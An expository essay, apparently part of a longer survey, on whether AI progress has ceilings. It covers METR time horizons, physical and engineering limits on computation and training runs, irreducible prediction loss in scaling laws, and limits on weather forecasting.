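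The data therefore can't supply a ceiling, and neither does the definition of a time horizon. A system's success rate normally falls as tasks get longer, and its horizon is the task length at which the rate drops below half. If the rate never dropped below half, the horizon would be infinite. According to a note published by METR (2026), there is a good argument that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do essentially any intellectual work a person can, would have an infinite horizon. To become infinite, time horizons would have to grow faster than exponentially at some point. An infinite time horizon would break no law of physics, unlike Stine's infinite speed.

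METR's measurements have a ceiling. Readings above 16 hours on its earlier set of tasks were unreliable because the set had too few long tasks, which is one reason METR built a harder one. A model can also level off in one kind of work while improving in another. In a January note, METR reported that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by looking at the screen.

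In the November tests, METR also asked models to design new evaluations of AI, a task that is hard to score automatically. Its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models had still improved, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for the newest ones, so it would be a mistake to treat the weak results as a limit.

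Time horizons, unlike speed and efficiency, also lack a scale on which equal steps mean equal amounts. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps, so claims that progress is exponential or has stalled depend on the choice of measure. That choice matters less to someone who only wants to know when models will complete month-long software tasks.

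Physical limits on computing don't supply a ceiling either, because nobody can convert a number of operations into hours of human work. Computing power could still affect the pace of progress. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, discusses a separate METR study that found AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. He thinks this rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power for experiments would hold back research, but that a shortage could still do so later. That would slow the growth of time horizons but wouldn't cap them.

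## Physical limits on computing hardware and training runs

Physicists and engineers have estimated how much arithmetic one could get from a kilogram of matter, a joule of energy or a three-month training run. The most general limits are more than twenty orders of magnitude beyond today's hardware. The limits that could matter within a decade apply only to particular ways of building chips or training models.

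### The fastest possible kilogram

Hans-Joachim Bremermann, a mathematician at Berkeley, published an early estimate of the maximum speed of computation in *Self-Organizing Systems-1962* (1962). A computer has to represent information physically, for instance by the presence or absence of a packet of energy. By Einstein's formula, a computer of mass *m* has at most *mc*² of energy to divide into packets. Bremermann took the uncertainty principle to mean that detecting a packet of energy Δ*E* takes at least *h*/Δ*E*, where *h* is Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Smaller packets are more numerous but take longer to read, and the two effects cancel, so the computer can process at most *mc*²/*h* bits per second however it divides its energy. Bremermann rounded this up to 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second for each gram.

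He called this a "conjecture" and used it to argue that faster computers would never make brute-force search practical. At his rate, a computer with the mass of the Earth would process about 4 × 10⁹² bits in ten billion years, while chess has about 10¹²⁰ possible sequences of moves.

Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* reports that critics accused Bremermann of misreading the uncertainty principle as a limit on how long it takes to measure an energy. The principle actually limits how quickly a system can change. A system whose energy is uncertain by Δ*E* needs a time of at least *h*/4Δ*E* to reach a state that a measurement can reliably tell apart from the old one. This bound does not limit speed in terms of average energy, because a system with little energy on average can have a very large uncertainty.

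Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, closed the gap with a short proof. A quantum system is usually in a combination of states with different energies *E*₁, *E*₂ and so on, with weights *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on that add up to 1. Each part oscillates at a frequency proportional to its energy. The state at time *t* is fully distinguishable from the starting state only if two sums are both zero:

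Σ *p*ᵢ cos(2π*E*ᵢ*t*/*h*) = 0 and Σ *p*ᵢ sin(2π*E*ᵢ*t*/*h*) = 0.

For any *x* that isn't negative, cos *x* + (2/π) sin *x* is at least 1 − 2*x*/π. Put *x* = 2π*E*ᵢ*t*/*h*, multiply by *p*ᵢ and add up all the parts. The left side comes to zero and the right side to 1 − 4*Et*/*h*, where *E* is the average energy above the lowest the system can have. It follows that

*t* ≥ *h*/4*E*.

A system that is half at zero energy and half at 2*E* reaches this bound by flipping between two states. A system that runs through a long series of different states can go only half as fast, at about 3 × 10³³ steps per second for each joule. The computer must contain this energy but need not use it up, so the bound is separate from Landauer's.

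Lloyd applied the two-state rate to a one-kilogram computer and assumed that all of its *mc*², or 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, was available for computing. The result is 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Before rounding, this is exactly four times Bremermann's figure, so Bremermann's faulty argument came close to the right answer, much as Carnot's did. Spreading the energy over more processors does not change the total, because each one slows down in proportion.

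Nvidia's Rubin chip performs about 5 × 10¹⁶ 4-bit operations per second. If the chip weighs about a kilogram with its packaging and each operation counts as a hundred logical steps, the chip is 32 orders of magnitude short of Lloyd's limit.

Nobody knows how to build Lloyd's computer. With all its mass turned into energy, it would be a plasma at about 600 million kelvin, and someone would have to control every particle in it. It would also make errors and have to get rid of the random bits that record them. If it radiated them from its surface, it would overheat unless it made fewer than one error in ten billion operations. Even then it would need a power supply of 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the output of the Sun.

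Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter is lower. A kilogram has about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit and took part in 10¹⁵ operations each second, the total would be 10⁴⁰ operations per second, which is still 21 orders of magnitude beyond today's chips. Getting data in and out would be slow, since reading even 10²³ bits one after another at 10¹² bits per second would take more than 3,000 years.

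*Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* accounts for gravity and derives limits lower than Lloyd's by three orders of magnitude for parallel computation and nine for serial computation. Real hardware is also far below these limits.

### A loophole in the speed limit

Margolus and Levitin proved a limit on how often a system can change into a state fully distinguishable from its previous one. To derive a limit on computing from this, Lloyd had to assume that each logical operation involves one such change. In *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, the physicist Stephen Jordan (2017) designed a machine for which this assumption is false, even though it seems obvious because flipping a bit from 0 to 1 is such a change.

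Jordan's machine has a counter that tracks which step the program has reached. The counter is in a quantum combination of many steps at once, rather than at a single step as in an ordinary computer, and these steps span a range about as wide as the whole program. A moment later the spread has moved forward a few steps, but it mostly overlaps its earlier position, so the new state is hard to distinguish from the old one. The machine passes through only about three fully distinguishable states, however many operations it performs.

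If the counter is spread out, part of the program might seem to have run before the start, or not to have run by the end. Jordan avoids this by adding idle steps before and after the real ones. In his worked example, a measurement at the end gives the finished answer at least 88 percent of the time. For a program of *G* operations, the operations per second per joule grow in proportion to *G*, without limit.

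The counter needs a separate quantum bit for every step, so longer programs need bigger machines. Jordan concludes that a true limit on computing speed also requires limits on information density and signal speed. Physics sets both, but we can't calculate the combined limit from energy alone, as Lloyd calculated his.

### How much a box can remember

The Bekenstein bound limits how much information can fit in a region of a given size and energy. Bousso (2018), in *Black hole entropy and the Bekenstein bound*, describes how it grew out of a puzzle about the second law of thermodynamics. If someone drops a box of hot gas into a black hole, an outside observer can no longer see the gas's entropy or check that total entropy never falls. In 1972 Jacob Bekenstein proposed that black holes have their own entropy, proportional to their surface area.

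The black hole's entropy then has to rise by at least as much as the box takes in with it. To make the rise as small as possible, lower the box slowly on a rope and let its weight do work on the way down, as a falling weight drives a clock. The closer the box gets, the less energy it has left to add to the black hole. But a box of radius *R* touches the surface while its centre is still a distance *R* away, so it can't give up everything. With the speed of light and Boltzmann's constant set to 1, a box of energy *E* adds a mass of at least

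δ*M* = *ER*/4*GM*

to a black hole of mass *M*, where *G* is the gravitational constant. A black hole's entropy is 4π*GM*²/ħ, with ħ = *h*/2π, so it rises by 8π*GM* δ*M*/ħ. Both *G* and *M* cancel, and the entropy *S* of the box must satisfy

*S* ≤ 2π*ER*/ħ,

or 2π*kER*/ħ*c* in ordinary units. Nothing about black holes or gravity is left in the formula.

Physicists argued about this for decades. William Unruh and Robert Wald thought that known quantum effects already protect the second law when the box is near the black hole, and that the bound therefore doesn't follow from that law. Others looked for counterexamples, many of which Don Page reviews in *The Bekenstein Bound* (2018). For example, if nature had enough kinds of particle with the same energy, a box containing one particle of unknown kind could have arbitrarily high entropy. Certain fields between metal plates have less energy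 than empty space, which would make the bound negative.

Bekenstein replied that one has to count the energy of the whole system, including the plates. Page points out that in quantum theory the whole system has no sharp edge, so only an infinitely large sphere is sure to contain all of it, and the bound then sets no limit. He tried a more precise definition of *R* and found that some states with very little energy break the bound.

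Casini (2008), in *Relative entropy and the Bekenstein bound*, defines the entropy and energy of a region by comparison with empty space. With these definitions, the bound follows from the mathematical fact that a quantity measuring how far a state differs from empty space can't be negative. It holds however many kinds of particle there are. But the bound then follows from existing quantum theory and, in Casini's view, adds no new restriction to it.

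For a kilogram in a one-litre sphere, Bekenstein's formula gives a bound of about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. A large solid-state drive holds about 10¹⁵ bits and weighs less than a kilogram, so it is at least 26 orders of magnitude below the bound. The bound is far above what seems possible for that mass and volume. Lloyd estimates that a kilogram of energy in the form of radiation could store about 2 × 10³¹ bits in a litre. Black holes reach the bound, but a one-kilogram black hole would be so small that it could hold only 4 × 10¹⁶ bits, about as much as 40 large drives.

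### Arithmetic per joule

The limit on energy use is much closer. Reilly and Lloyd (2025) estimate in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* that a transistor in a recent chip dissipates about 10⁻¹⁶ joules per operation, about 35,000 times the Landauer limit for erasing one bit.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) turns the Landauer limit into a limit on FLOP. At room temperature, one joule is enough to erase about 3 × 10²⁰ bits. An operation on 8-bit numbers takes in two of them and puts out one, so it loses at least 8 bits, and Forethought allows a couple more for intermediate results. Ten erasures per operation gives

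3 × 10²⁰ / 10 = 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule.

Forethought put the best chips of March 2025 at about 10¹³, which left 6.5 orders of magnitude.

The figure for 2026 is about the same. Rubin performs roughly 1.75 × 10¹⁶ 8-bit operations per second and draws around 2 kilowatts, or a little under 10¹³ operations per joule. Using 4-bit numbers raises this to about 2.5 × 10¹³, but a 4-bit operation also erases fewer bits, so the physical limit on operations per joule rises too.

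Ten erasures is optimistic. A standard circuit for multiplying two 8-bit numbers has about 120 small blocks, each of which combines two or three bits and usually loses some information. If each block erased one bit, the ceiling would be about 3 × 10¹⁸. To erase only ten bits, the circuit would have to handle its intermediate results reversibly, and then there is no obvious reason it couldn't erase even fewer. Forethought notes that fully reversible computing could exceed its ceiling.

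### The ceiling for present-day chips

Almost all processors are made with a technology called CMOS, in which a transistor switches when charge flows onto or off it. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how energy-efficient this technology can become. The estimate includes the energy used to switch transistors and charge the wires between them, and the energy lost to leakage through transistors that are supposed to be off.

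They left leakage out of the final formula because it turned out to be small. In the best transistors they considered possible, a chip with 80 billion of them would leak only about 10⁻⁵ watts. At 10¹⁶ operations per joule, a chip doing 10¹⁴ operations per second would use 10⁻² watts for everything else. That leaves

*E* = *nQ* + *nγℓV*²

as the energy for one operation. Here *n* is the number of transistors that switch, *Q* is the energy lost in each switch, *γ* is the capacitance of a metre of wire (how much charge it takes per volt), *ℓ* is the length of wire for each transistor, and *V* is the voltage.

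Ho and colleagues estimated *Q* by starting with the Landauer limit and adding one or two orders of magnitude so that the transistor would be reliable. They give the limit as 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is *kT*, but the limit is *kT* ln 2, or 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The error hardly matters, because their range for *Q* covers a factor of more than thirty.

For *n*, they took a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers with about 300 transistors and assumed that a tenth of them switch during each multiplication, which gives 30. Real chips also need transistors for control. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it performs in a clock cycle. They therefore let *n* range from 30 to 3,000.

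| Quantity | Chips of about 2023 | Range for the best possible chip |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch, *Q* | 10⁻¹⁶ joules or more | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules |
| Wire capacitance, *γ* | 200 picofarads per metre | 20 to 200 |
| Wire per transistor, *ℓ* | about 240 nanometres | 12.5 to 190 |
| Voltage, *V* | about 0.7 volts | 0.1 to 0.6 |

The wires are the harder problem. Their capacitance per metre has hardly changed since 2007, because thinner wires have more resistance and so carry signals more slowly. Lowering the voltage saves a lot of energy, since the energy used is proportional to the square of the voltage. In theory a transistor can still switch at 0.036 volts, but its on current would then be only about four times its off current, and the chip would make too many errors. Leakage also becomes a problem again at low voltages, because the chip runs more slowly and leaks for longer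 during each operation.

If every quantity is set to the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, switching and wiring each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, which allows about 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. But Ho and colleagues drew many random values from the ranges. In most draws, either switching or wiring used much more energy than the other, which lowered the typical result to 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. Their estimate is uncertain by about a factor of five in either direction.

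To compare this with the H100, they assumed that the energy of an operation grows with the square of the number of bits. A limit of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule for 4-bit numbers then becomes 2.9 × 10¹⁴ for 16-bit numbers. The H100 managed 1.4 × 10¹², which left room for about a 200-fold improvement.

Rubin performs 2.5 × 10¹³ 4-bit operations per joule, still about 190 times below the estimated limit. Most of its improvement over the H100's figure comes from using 4 bits instead of 16, and the estimate of the limit already assumed 4 bits.

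This limit would eventually set a minimum price for computation. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, and the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000. If chips keep getting cheaper, electricity will make up a growing share of the total cost, and the electricity cost of a computation can fall only as far as efficiency allows.

### Chips that take their energy back

Ho and colleagues excluded chips that recover the energy they put into their transistors and wires. An ordinary chip connects a wire straight to the full voltage. If the wire has capacitance *C* and the path to it has resistance *R*, this wastes ½*CV*² as heat, however small *R* is. The wire then holds another ½*CV*², which the chip throws away when it empties the wire. Raising the voltage gradually over a time *τ* wastes only about

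(*RC*/*τ*)*CV*².

Taking twice as long to raise the voltage on a chip halves the energy lost. This is Carnot's rule about small temperature differences, with voltage in place of temperature. The chip can recover the remaining energy by lowering the voltage just as gradually.

To change a wire's charge gradually, the chip has to detect or record whether the wire is already charged, since the right change for a charged wire is wrong for an empty one. It must therefore keep enough information to undo each step, as reversible logic does. The chip also needs a power supply that can take energy back and return it many millions of times a second while losing little of it. Running slowly gives the transistors more time to leak current, and it takes more chips to do the same amount of work.

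Researchers at MIT built small reversible processors in the 1990s, and in 2000 Lloyd reported that reversible circuits had shown "considerable reductions in dissipation". In 2025 the British start-up Vaire Computing tested a chip that recovered part of the energy used by simple circuits, cutting their energy use by less than half. The test showed that the method works in ordinary silicon, but not that it would save energy in a processor able to run an AI model once the power supply and extra circuitry are included.

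Even a perfect reversible chip would have to dissipate some energy to correct its errors. If a bit goes wrong with probability *ε* at each step, Reilly and Lloyd put the minimum at roughly *kT* × *ε* ln(1/*ε*) per step. With one error in a million steps, this is about 50,000 times lower than the minimum for erasing a bit at every step. The limit would matter only for a reversible chip that lost very little energy in other ways.

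### Delay

Signal delay also limits chips. An H100 runs at 1.83 billion cycles per second, and light travels 16 centimetres in one cycle. The chip is about 3 centimetres across, so light could cross it within a cycle, but signals in its thin wires travel much more slowly. A chip designer can't spread the wires far apart to reduce their capacitance, because the signals would then take too long to arrive.

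Delays are much longer between chips. A message from one GPU to another takes about a microsecond, or 1,800 clock cycles. Combining results from eight GPUs in the same machine takes about ten microseconds. Even on a single GPU, Nvidia's older A100, multiplying two matrices (rectangular tables of numbers) of any size takes at least 4.5 microseconds because of the time needed to start the job. Light travels more than a kilometre in that time, so most of this delay has little to do with the speed of light.

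### How large can a training run be?

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, worked out how these delays affect a training run that has to finish in three months. A developer can use more GPUs to fit a bigger run into the same time, but this helps only if the GPUs can work in parallel, and some parts of training have to happen in order.

An AI model consists of layers, and each layer works on the output of the one before. Each batch of tokens (words or pieces of words) passes forward through all the layers, and then a calculation passes back through them to determine how to adjust the model's numerical values, or parameters. The next batch must be processed with the adjusted parameters, so it cannot begin until the adjustment is finished.

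Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume 100 layers, each with two matrix multiplications in each direction, which makes 400 in a row for every batch. They put the shortest possible time for each at 9 microseconds, including communication. The rest is arithmetic:

1. One batch takes at least 400 × 9 microseconds, or 3.6 milliseconds.
2. Three months is long enough for about 2.2 billion batches.
3. At 4 million tokens per batch, the model can see at most 8.6 × 10¹⁵ tokens.
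4. A common rule for using computation efficiently is to train on 20 tokens per parameter, so the model should have about 4.3 × 10¹⁴ parameters.
5. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for every token, or 2 × 10³¹ FLOP in all.

Adding GPUs cannot overcome this limit, because they would all have to wait for the same 400 steps. The limit grows with the square of the number of tokens, since a model that sees twice as many tokens should also have twice as many parameters. Doubling the batch size, halving the number of layers, or training for six months instead of three would therefore quadruple the limit.

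GPUs can calculate faster than they can fetch numbers. An H100 can do about 300 8-bit multiplications, each with an addition, in the time it takes to move one byte to or from its main memory. Multiplying two square matrices with *d* rows takes *d*³ multiplications but involves only 3*d*² numbers, so a GPU stays busy if its matrices have at least about 900 rows. Splitting a training run over more GPUs gives each of them smaller matrices, and past a certain point they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

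In the simulations, once a training run on H100s exceeds about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, utilisation (the share of a chip's arithmetic capacity in use) drops below 80 percent of what a single GPU can sustain. Adding GPUs still makes larger runs possible, but each one contributes less.

| Change | Largest efficient three-month run |
|---|---|
| H100s as they were in 2024 | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| All delays cut to a tenth | 1 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
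| Nvidia's fastest links between all GPUs | 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Both of these | 5 × 10³¹ FLOP |
| Same hardware, with batches that grow faster | 3 × 10³³ FLOP |

The last row matters most and is the least certain. A larger batch gives a better estimate of how to adjust the model, but once the estimate is accurate enough, adding more tokens is a waste. The useful batch size grows as models improve. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume it grows with the sixth root of the computation used. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported something closer to the cube root, and using that instead raises the limit by five orders of magnitude. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider this rather optimistic, partly because many of DeepSeek's models had trained on more data than the usual rule suggests.

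Cutting delays by more than a factor of ten would be difficult. A tenfold cut would leave 0.9 microseconds for each matrix multiplication and its communication, only a few times as long as it takes to fetch a single number from memory. Light travels 270 metres in that time, so the speed of light would also begin to limit communication across a large data centre.

When Erdil and Schneider-Joseph wrote in 2024, the largest training runs had used about 10²⁶ FLOP, and the record was growing by a factor of 4.2 each year. Developers now rarely publish these figures, but if growth continued at that pace, the largest runs of 2026 used roughly 10²⁷ FLOP. That would be about a tenth of the compute at which utilisation falls, and about a ten-thousandth of the compute at which a three-month run becomes impossible.

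Cost or electricity supply could stop the growth first. At 2024 rental prices, a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost more than a trillion dollars. At 10¹³ FLOP per joule, a run at the final limit would need about 280 gigawatts for three months, even if no chip were ever idle. That is more than half of average electricity use in the United States.

The analysis also covers only training in which a model learns to predict existing text. Developers now use much of their computation for reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers. The model writes each answer one token at a time, which adds sequential steps, but it can write many answers in parallel.

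### What kind of limit each one is

Several of these bounds combine a law of physics with an assumption about design, and the two parts belong to different kinds.

| Bound | Kind of limit | Distance from 2026 hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Bremermann's 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second per gram | Conjecture, replaced by Margolus and Levitin's theorem | about 32 orders of magnitude |
| Margolus and Levitin's *h*/4*E* | Law-based, for changes of state | – |
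| Lloyd's 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second per kilogram | Model-based, if each operation is a full change of state | about 32 |
| Bekenstein's 1.6 × 10⁴² bits for a kilogram in a litre | Law-based, with Casini's definitions | at least 26 |
| 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule | Law-based for each erasure, design ceiling for arithmetic | about 6.5 |
| 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule | Design ceiling for CMOS | about 2.3 |
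| 2 × 10³¹ FLOP in three months | Design ceiling, calculated from a model of training | about 4 |
| 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in three months | Design ceiling, calculated from a model of training | about 1 |

The two limits on training runs depend on fitted curves, though none of these limits is simply a fitted plateau. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph took the growth of batch sizes and layer counts from trends in existing models, and nobody has derived either from a law. The calculation with DeepSeek's figures shows that a modest change in one of those curves can move the limit further than any hardware improvement they considered.

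Measuring the distance to each limit in years also changes the order of the limits. Ho and colleagues cite a doubling time of 2.7 years for GPU energy efficiency. At that rate, chips would reach the CMOS ceiling in about 20 years. Training runs have further to go but have been growing much faster. If they keep growing 4.2-fold a year, they would pass 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about 2028 and reach 2 × 10³¹ in about 2033.

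## Noise, chaos and the floor on prediction error

No amount of computing power would let a model predict the toss of a fair coin. Language models learn by predicting text, which is also partly unpredictable, so their error has a floor that larger training runs can't lower. This floor is the nearest counterpart in machine learning to Shannon's limit on communication, and both depend on entropy.

### The error that remains

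Developers measure a model's prediction error by its loss. The model assigns a probability to every possible outcome, and its loss is −log₂ of the probability it assigned to the outcome that occurred. The loss is 1 bit if that probability was 50 percent, 2 bits if it was 25 percent and zero if it was 100 percent.

A coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time has an entropy of 0.881 bits per toss. The table shows the average loss of predictors that assign heads the same probability on every toss.

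| Probability given to heads | Average loss (bits) | Loss above the entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.000 | 0.119 |
| 60% | 0.912 | 0.031 |
| 70% | 0.881 | 0 |
| 90% | 1.103 | 0.222 |

In general, if the outcomes have true probabilities *p*ᵢ and the predictor gives them *q*ᵢ, the average loss is

*L* = *H* + Σ *p*ᵢ log₂(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ),

where *H* is the entropy. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, split the loss of language models in the same way. The sum is the avoidable error, and it can't be negative. For any positive *x*, ln *x* is at most *x* − 1, so

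Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*q*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ) ≤ Σ (*q*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ) = 0,

because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. Turning the fraction upside down changes the sign. The lowest possible average loss is therefore *H*, which AI researchers call the irreducible loss.

The floor depends on what the predictor knows. Suppose someone picks at random between a red coin that lands heads 95 percent of the time and a blue one that lands heads 45 percent of the time. Heads still comes up in 70 percent of all tosses, but knowing the colour lowers the predictor's floor from 0.881 to 0.640 bits. Measuring how fast the coin spins as it leaves the hand could lower it further.

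### Shannon's guessing game

The true probabilities for English are unknown, but Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) gave a way to estimate its entropy. A person who knew the text so far guessed the next character, choosing from 26 letters and a space, until they got it right. In one passage of 102 characters, the first guess was right 79 times.

Shannon then looked only at how many guesses each character took. An identical twin of the guesser, who would make the same guesses, could rebuild the passage from these numbers. The numbers therefore contain all the information in the text, and the entropy calculated from their frequencies is an upper bound on the entropy of English.

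Shannon also derived a lower bound on the entropy. If the first guess is right 80 percent of the time and the second guess is right in all other cases, the entropy could be as high as 0.72 bits per character, when every character is an 80–20 choice between two candidates. It could also be as low as 0.4 bits, when 60 percent of characters are certain and the rest are even choices between two. He proved that the true entropy must lie between two extremes of this kind.

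When the guesser knew the 100 preceding letters, Shannon's bounds were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter, compared with 4.75 for a random string of the same 27 characters. Apart from sampling error, the upper bound holds however badly people guess, but Shannon had proved the lower bound only for a perfect guesser. He argued from rough calculations that human mistakes didn't invalidate it. He also thought English might be even more predictable to someone who knew whole paragraphs or chapters.

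Later guessing experiments gave similar figures. *Entropy of Ukrainian* (2026) reports about 1.20 bits per character for Ukrainian and cites a 2019 estimate of 1.22 for English. Both experiments ran online, where some participants cheated or lost interest. More careful measurements would probably give lower numbers.

Language models can play the same game with far more context. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, ran four of them on web pages. With 100 characters of context, the results fell within Shannon's range. The loss kept falling slowly as the context grew to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off. Only poetry seemed to reach a plateau. The entropy per character of very long texts might approach zero, as one earlier researcher conjectured, but the measurements stop at contexts much too short to show that.

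A model's average loss on text it has not seen before is an upper bound on the entropy of that kind of text. A better model can lower this bound, but no model's loss can show that the bound has reached the entropy.

### The constant in scaling laws

AI researchers also estimate the floor by extrapolation. They train many models of different sizes, plot the losses and fit a formula such as

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β,

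where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. As both grow, the last two terms shrink towards zero and leave the constant *E*.

The best-known fit comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which introduced DeepMind's Chinchilla model. The researchers trained more than 400 models and obtained *E* = 1.69 nats per token, which they identified with the "entropy of natural text". One nat is 1.44 bits, so at four to five characters per token, *E* is roughly 0.5 to 0.6 bits per character.

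Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published graph and refitted the same formula, which gave a floor of 1.82. The original fitting program had stopped before it found the best values. For a model of Chinchilla's size and training data, the new fit lowers the estimated avoidable error by about a third, from 0.23 to 0.16 nats.

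Changing the formula can matter even more. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted two formulas to the same 117 training runs on computer code. One gave a floor of 0.22 and the other less than a millionth. The researchers defend the tiny value by pointing out that almost any passage of 4,000 tokens occurs only once in a finite dataset, so the same token always follows it. That explains how a model could memorise its training data, but it doesn't show that the next token in new code is predictable, because we can't tell from one observed continuation how many others were possible.

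The constant also affects the rest of the fit. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that leaving it out changes the exponent for one family of models by nearly a factor of two. For recent web text, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues use a floor of 0.46 bits (0.317 nats) per byte, with a range of 0.38 to 0.48 bits, where a byte is about one character of English.

Shannon could calculate the capacity of a telephone line because he had specified its noise. For English, the theorem guarantees only that prediction error has a floor, which might be zero. Researchers estimate the floor by fitting a curve to the errors of models that have not reached it and finding where the curve would level off. The estimate depends on the formula used for the curve, the kind of text and the length of context.

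### Lower loss and better answers

Even if we knew the floor exactly, we could predict little about how useful a model could become. DeepMind trained Chinchilla and an earlier model, Gopher, with about the same amount of computation. Chinchilla's loss on one collection of web pages was 0.667 bits per byte, 3.5 percent lower than Gopher's 0.691. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6 percent correctly and Gopher 60.0 percent, so Chinchilla made 19 percent fewer mistakes.

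Loss is an average over every token, and much of it comes from choices that hardly matter, such as whether a writer uses "big" or "large". Suppose one token in a thousand gives the result of a calculation. Raising the probability of the right result from 50 to 99 percent makes the model far more useful, but lowers the average loss by only about 0.001 bits per token. When developers train a model by rewarding correct answers, the model no longer has to predict which words a person would have written.

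The floor does limit tasks in which success means predicting the random part itself. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) argues that a company that needs a loss below a task's floor cannot reach it by scaling. It proposes redefining the task and leaving the subjective part to people. For example, a model can write a good slogan even if it cannot predict which of two equally good slogans a manager will pick.

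### Two weeks of weather

A coin toss is unpredictable because the predictor doesn't know enough about it. Weather forecasters have the same problem, and chaos makes it worse, because small errors in their estimate of the atmosphere's current state grow over time.

In 1966 a group led by the meteorologist Jule Charney reported that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. At that rate, an error grows sevenfold in two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the familiar two-week limit on weather forecasts to this result. But if errors double at a steady rate, each halving of the initial error adds another five days of useful forecast, so there is no fixed limit.

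Edward Lorenz's 1969 argument was more pessimistic. Small eddies change faster than large weather systems, so errors in them also grow faster, and then spread to larger scales. Suppose errors take five days to spread from systems of one size to systems twice as large. In the kind of turbulence Lorenz considered, the same step between systems half as large takes about 0.63 times as long. Measuring ever finer detail then extends the forecast by less and less:

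5 + 3.1 + 2.0 + … = 13.5 days.

The five-day figure is made up, but any starting figure gives a finite total. Better instruments could never extend the forecast beyond that total unless they removed the error completely. Meteorologists call this the "real" butterfly effect.

Lorenz's limit comes from a model that left out some of the processes that drive real weather, as he later acknowledged. Vonich and Hakim cite more realistic simulations in which errors level off after about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. Actual forecasts don't reach that far. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026), forecasts from two AI models stayed useful for about nine days by a common measure.

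The limit also applies only to day-to-day weather. *S2S-JEPA* (Dong and Mengaldo, 2026) trained an AI model to predict only the slowly changing parts of the atmosphere, two weeks to two months ahead. The model roughly matched the leading physics-based system and beat it on several measures in weeks five and six.

### A forecast tuned with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim tested the two-week limit with GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model that predicts the weather in six-hour steps. They repeated this procedure for 732 starting times in 2020:

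1. Run a forecast from the recorded state of the atmosphere.
2. Compare it with what the weather actually did over the following days.
3. Calculate how to change the starting state to make the forecast more accurate.
4. Change it slightly and run the forecast again, many times over.

The tuned forecasts had 86 percent less error at day 10 than the ordinary ones, and every one of the 732 improved by at least 77 percent. For 61 of the starting times, Vonich and Hakim tuned the forecasts over 32 days with more precise arithmetic. These forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days, compared with nine days for ordinary AI forecasts by the same measure.

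GraphCast can follow the real weather for about four weeks if it starts from certain adjusted states. The adjustments were about as large as the usual errors in measuring the atmosphere, so measurements alone would not have ruled these states out.

But nobody could have made these forecasts in 2020, because the tuning used the weather they were supposed to predict. Vonich and Hakim offer no way to find such a starting state in advance. When they added the average change to every starting state, the error fell by only 1 to 2 percent.

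They still saw the result as evidence against Lorenz's limit. GraphCast can't represent small eddies, so if errors in those eddies ruin every forecast within two weeks, no starting state should have produced a good forecast for longer than that. But tuning may have compensated for GraphCast's own mistakes. When they gave the tuned states to Pangu-Weather, a different AI model, its error at day 4 fell by only 21 percent, compared with 62 percent for GraphCast.

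Vonich and Hakim's next study, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), made this explanation more likely. They left the starting state unchanged and tuned GraphCast itself, separately for each of 36 dates. This cut the error over ten days by 76 percent, compared with 79 percent for tuning the starting state. Adjusting just 1,536 of the adjustable parameters cut the day-10 error by 71 percent. With hindsight, then, changing either the model or the starting state can compensate for errors in the other.

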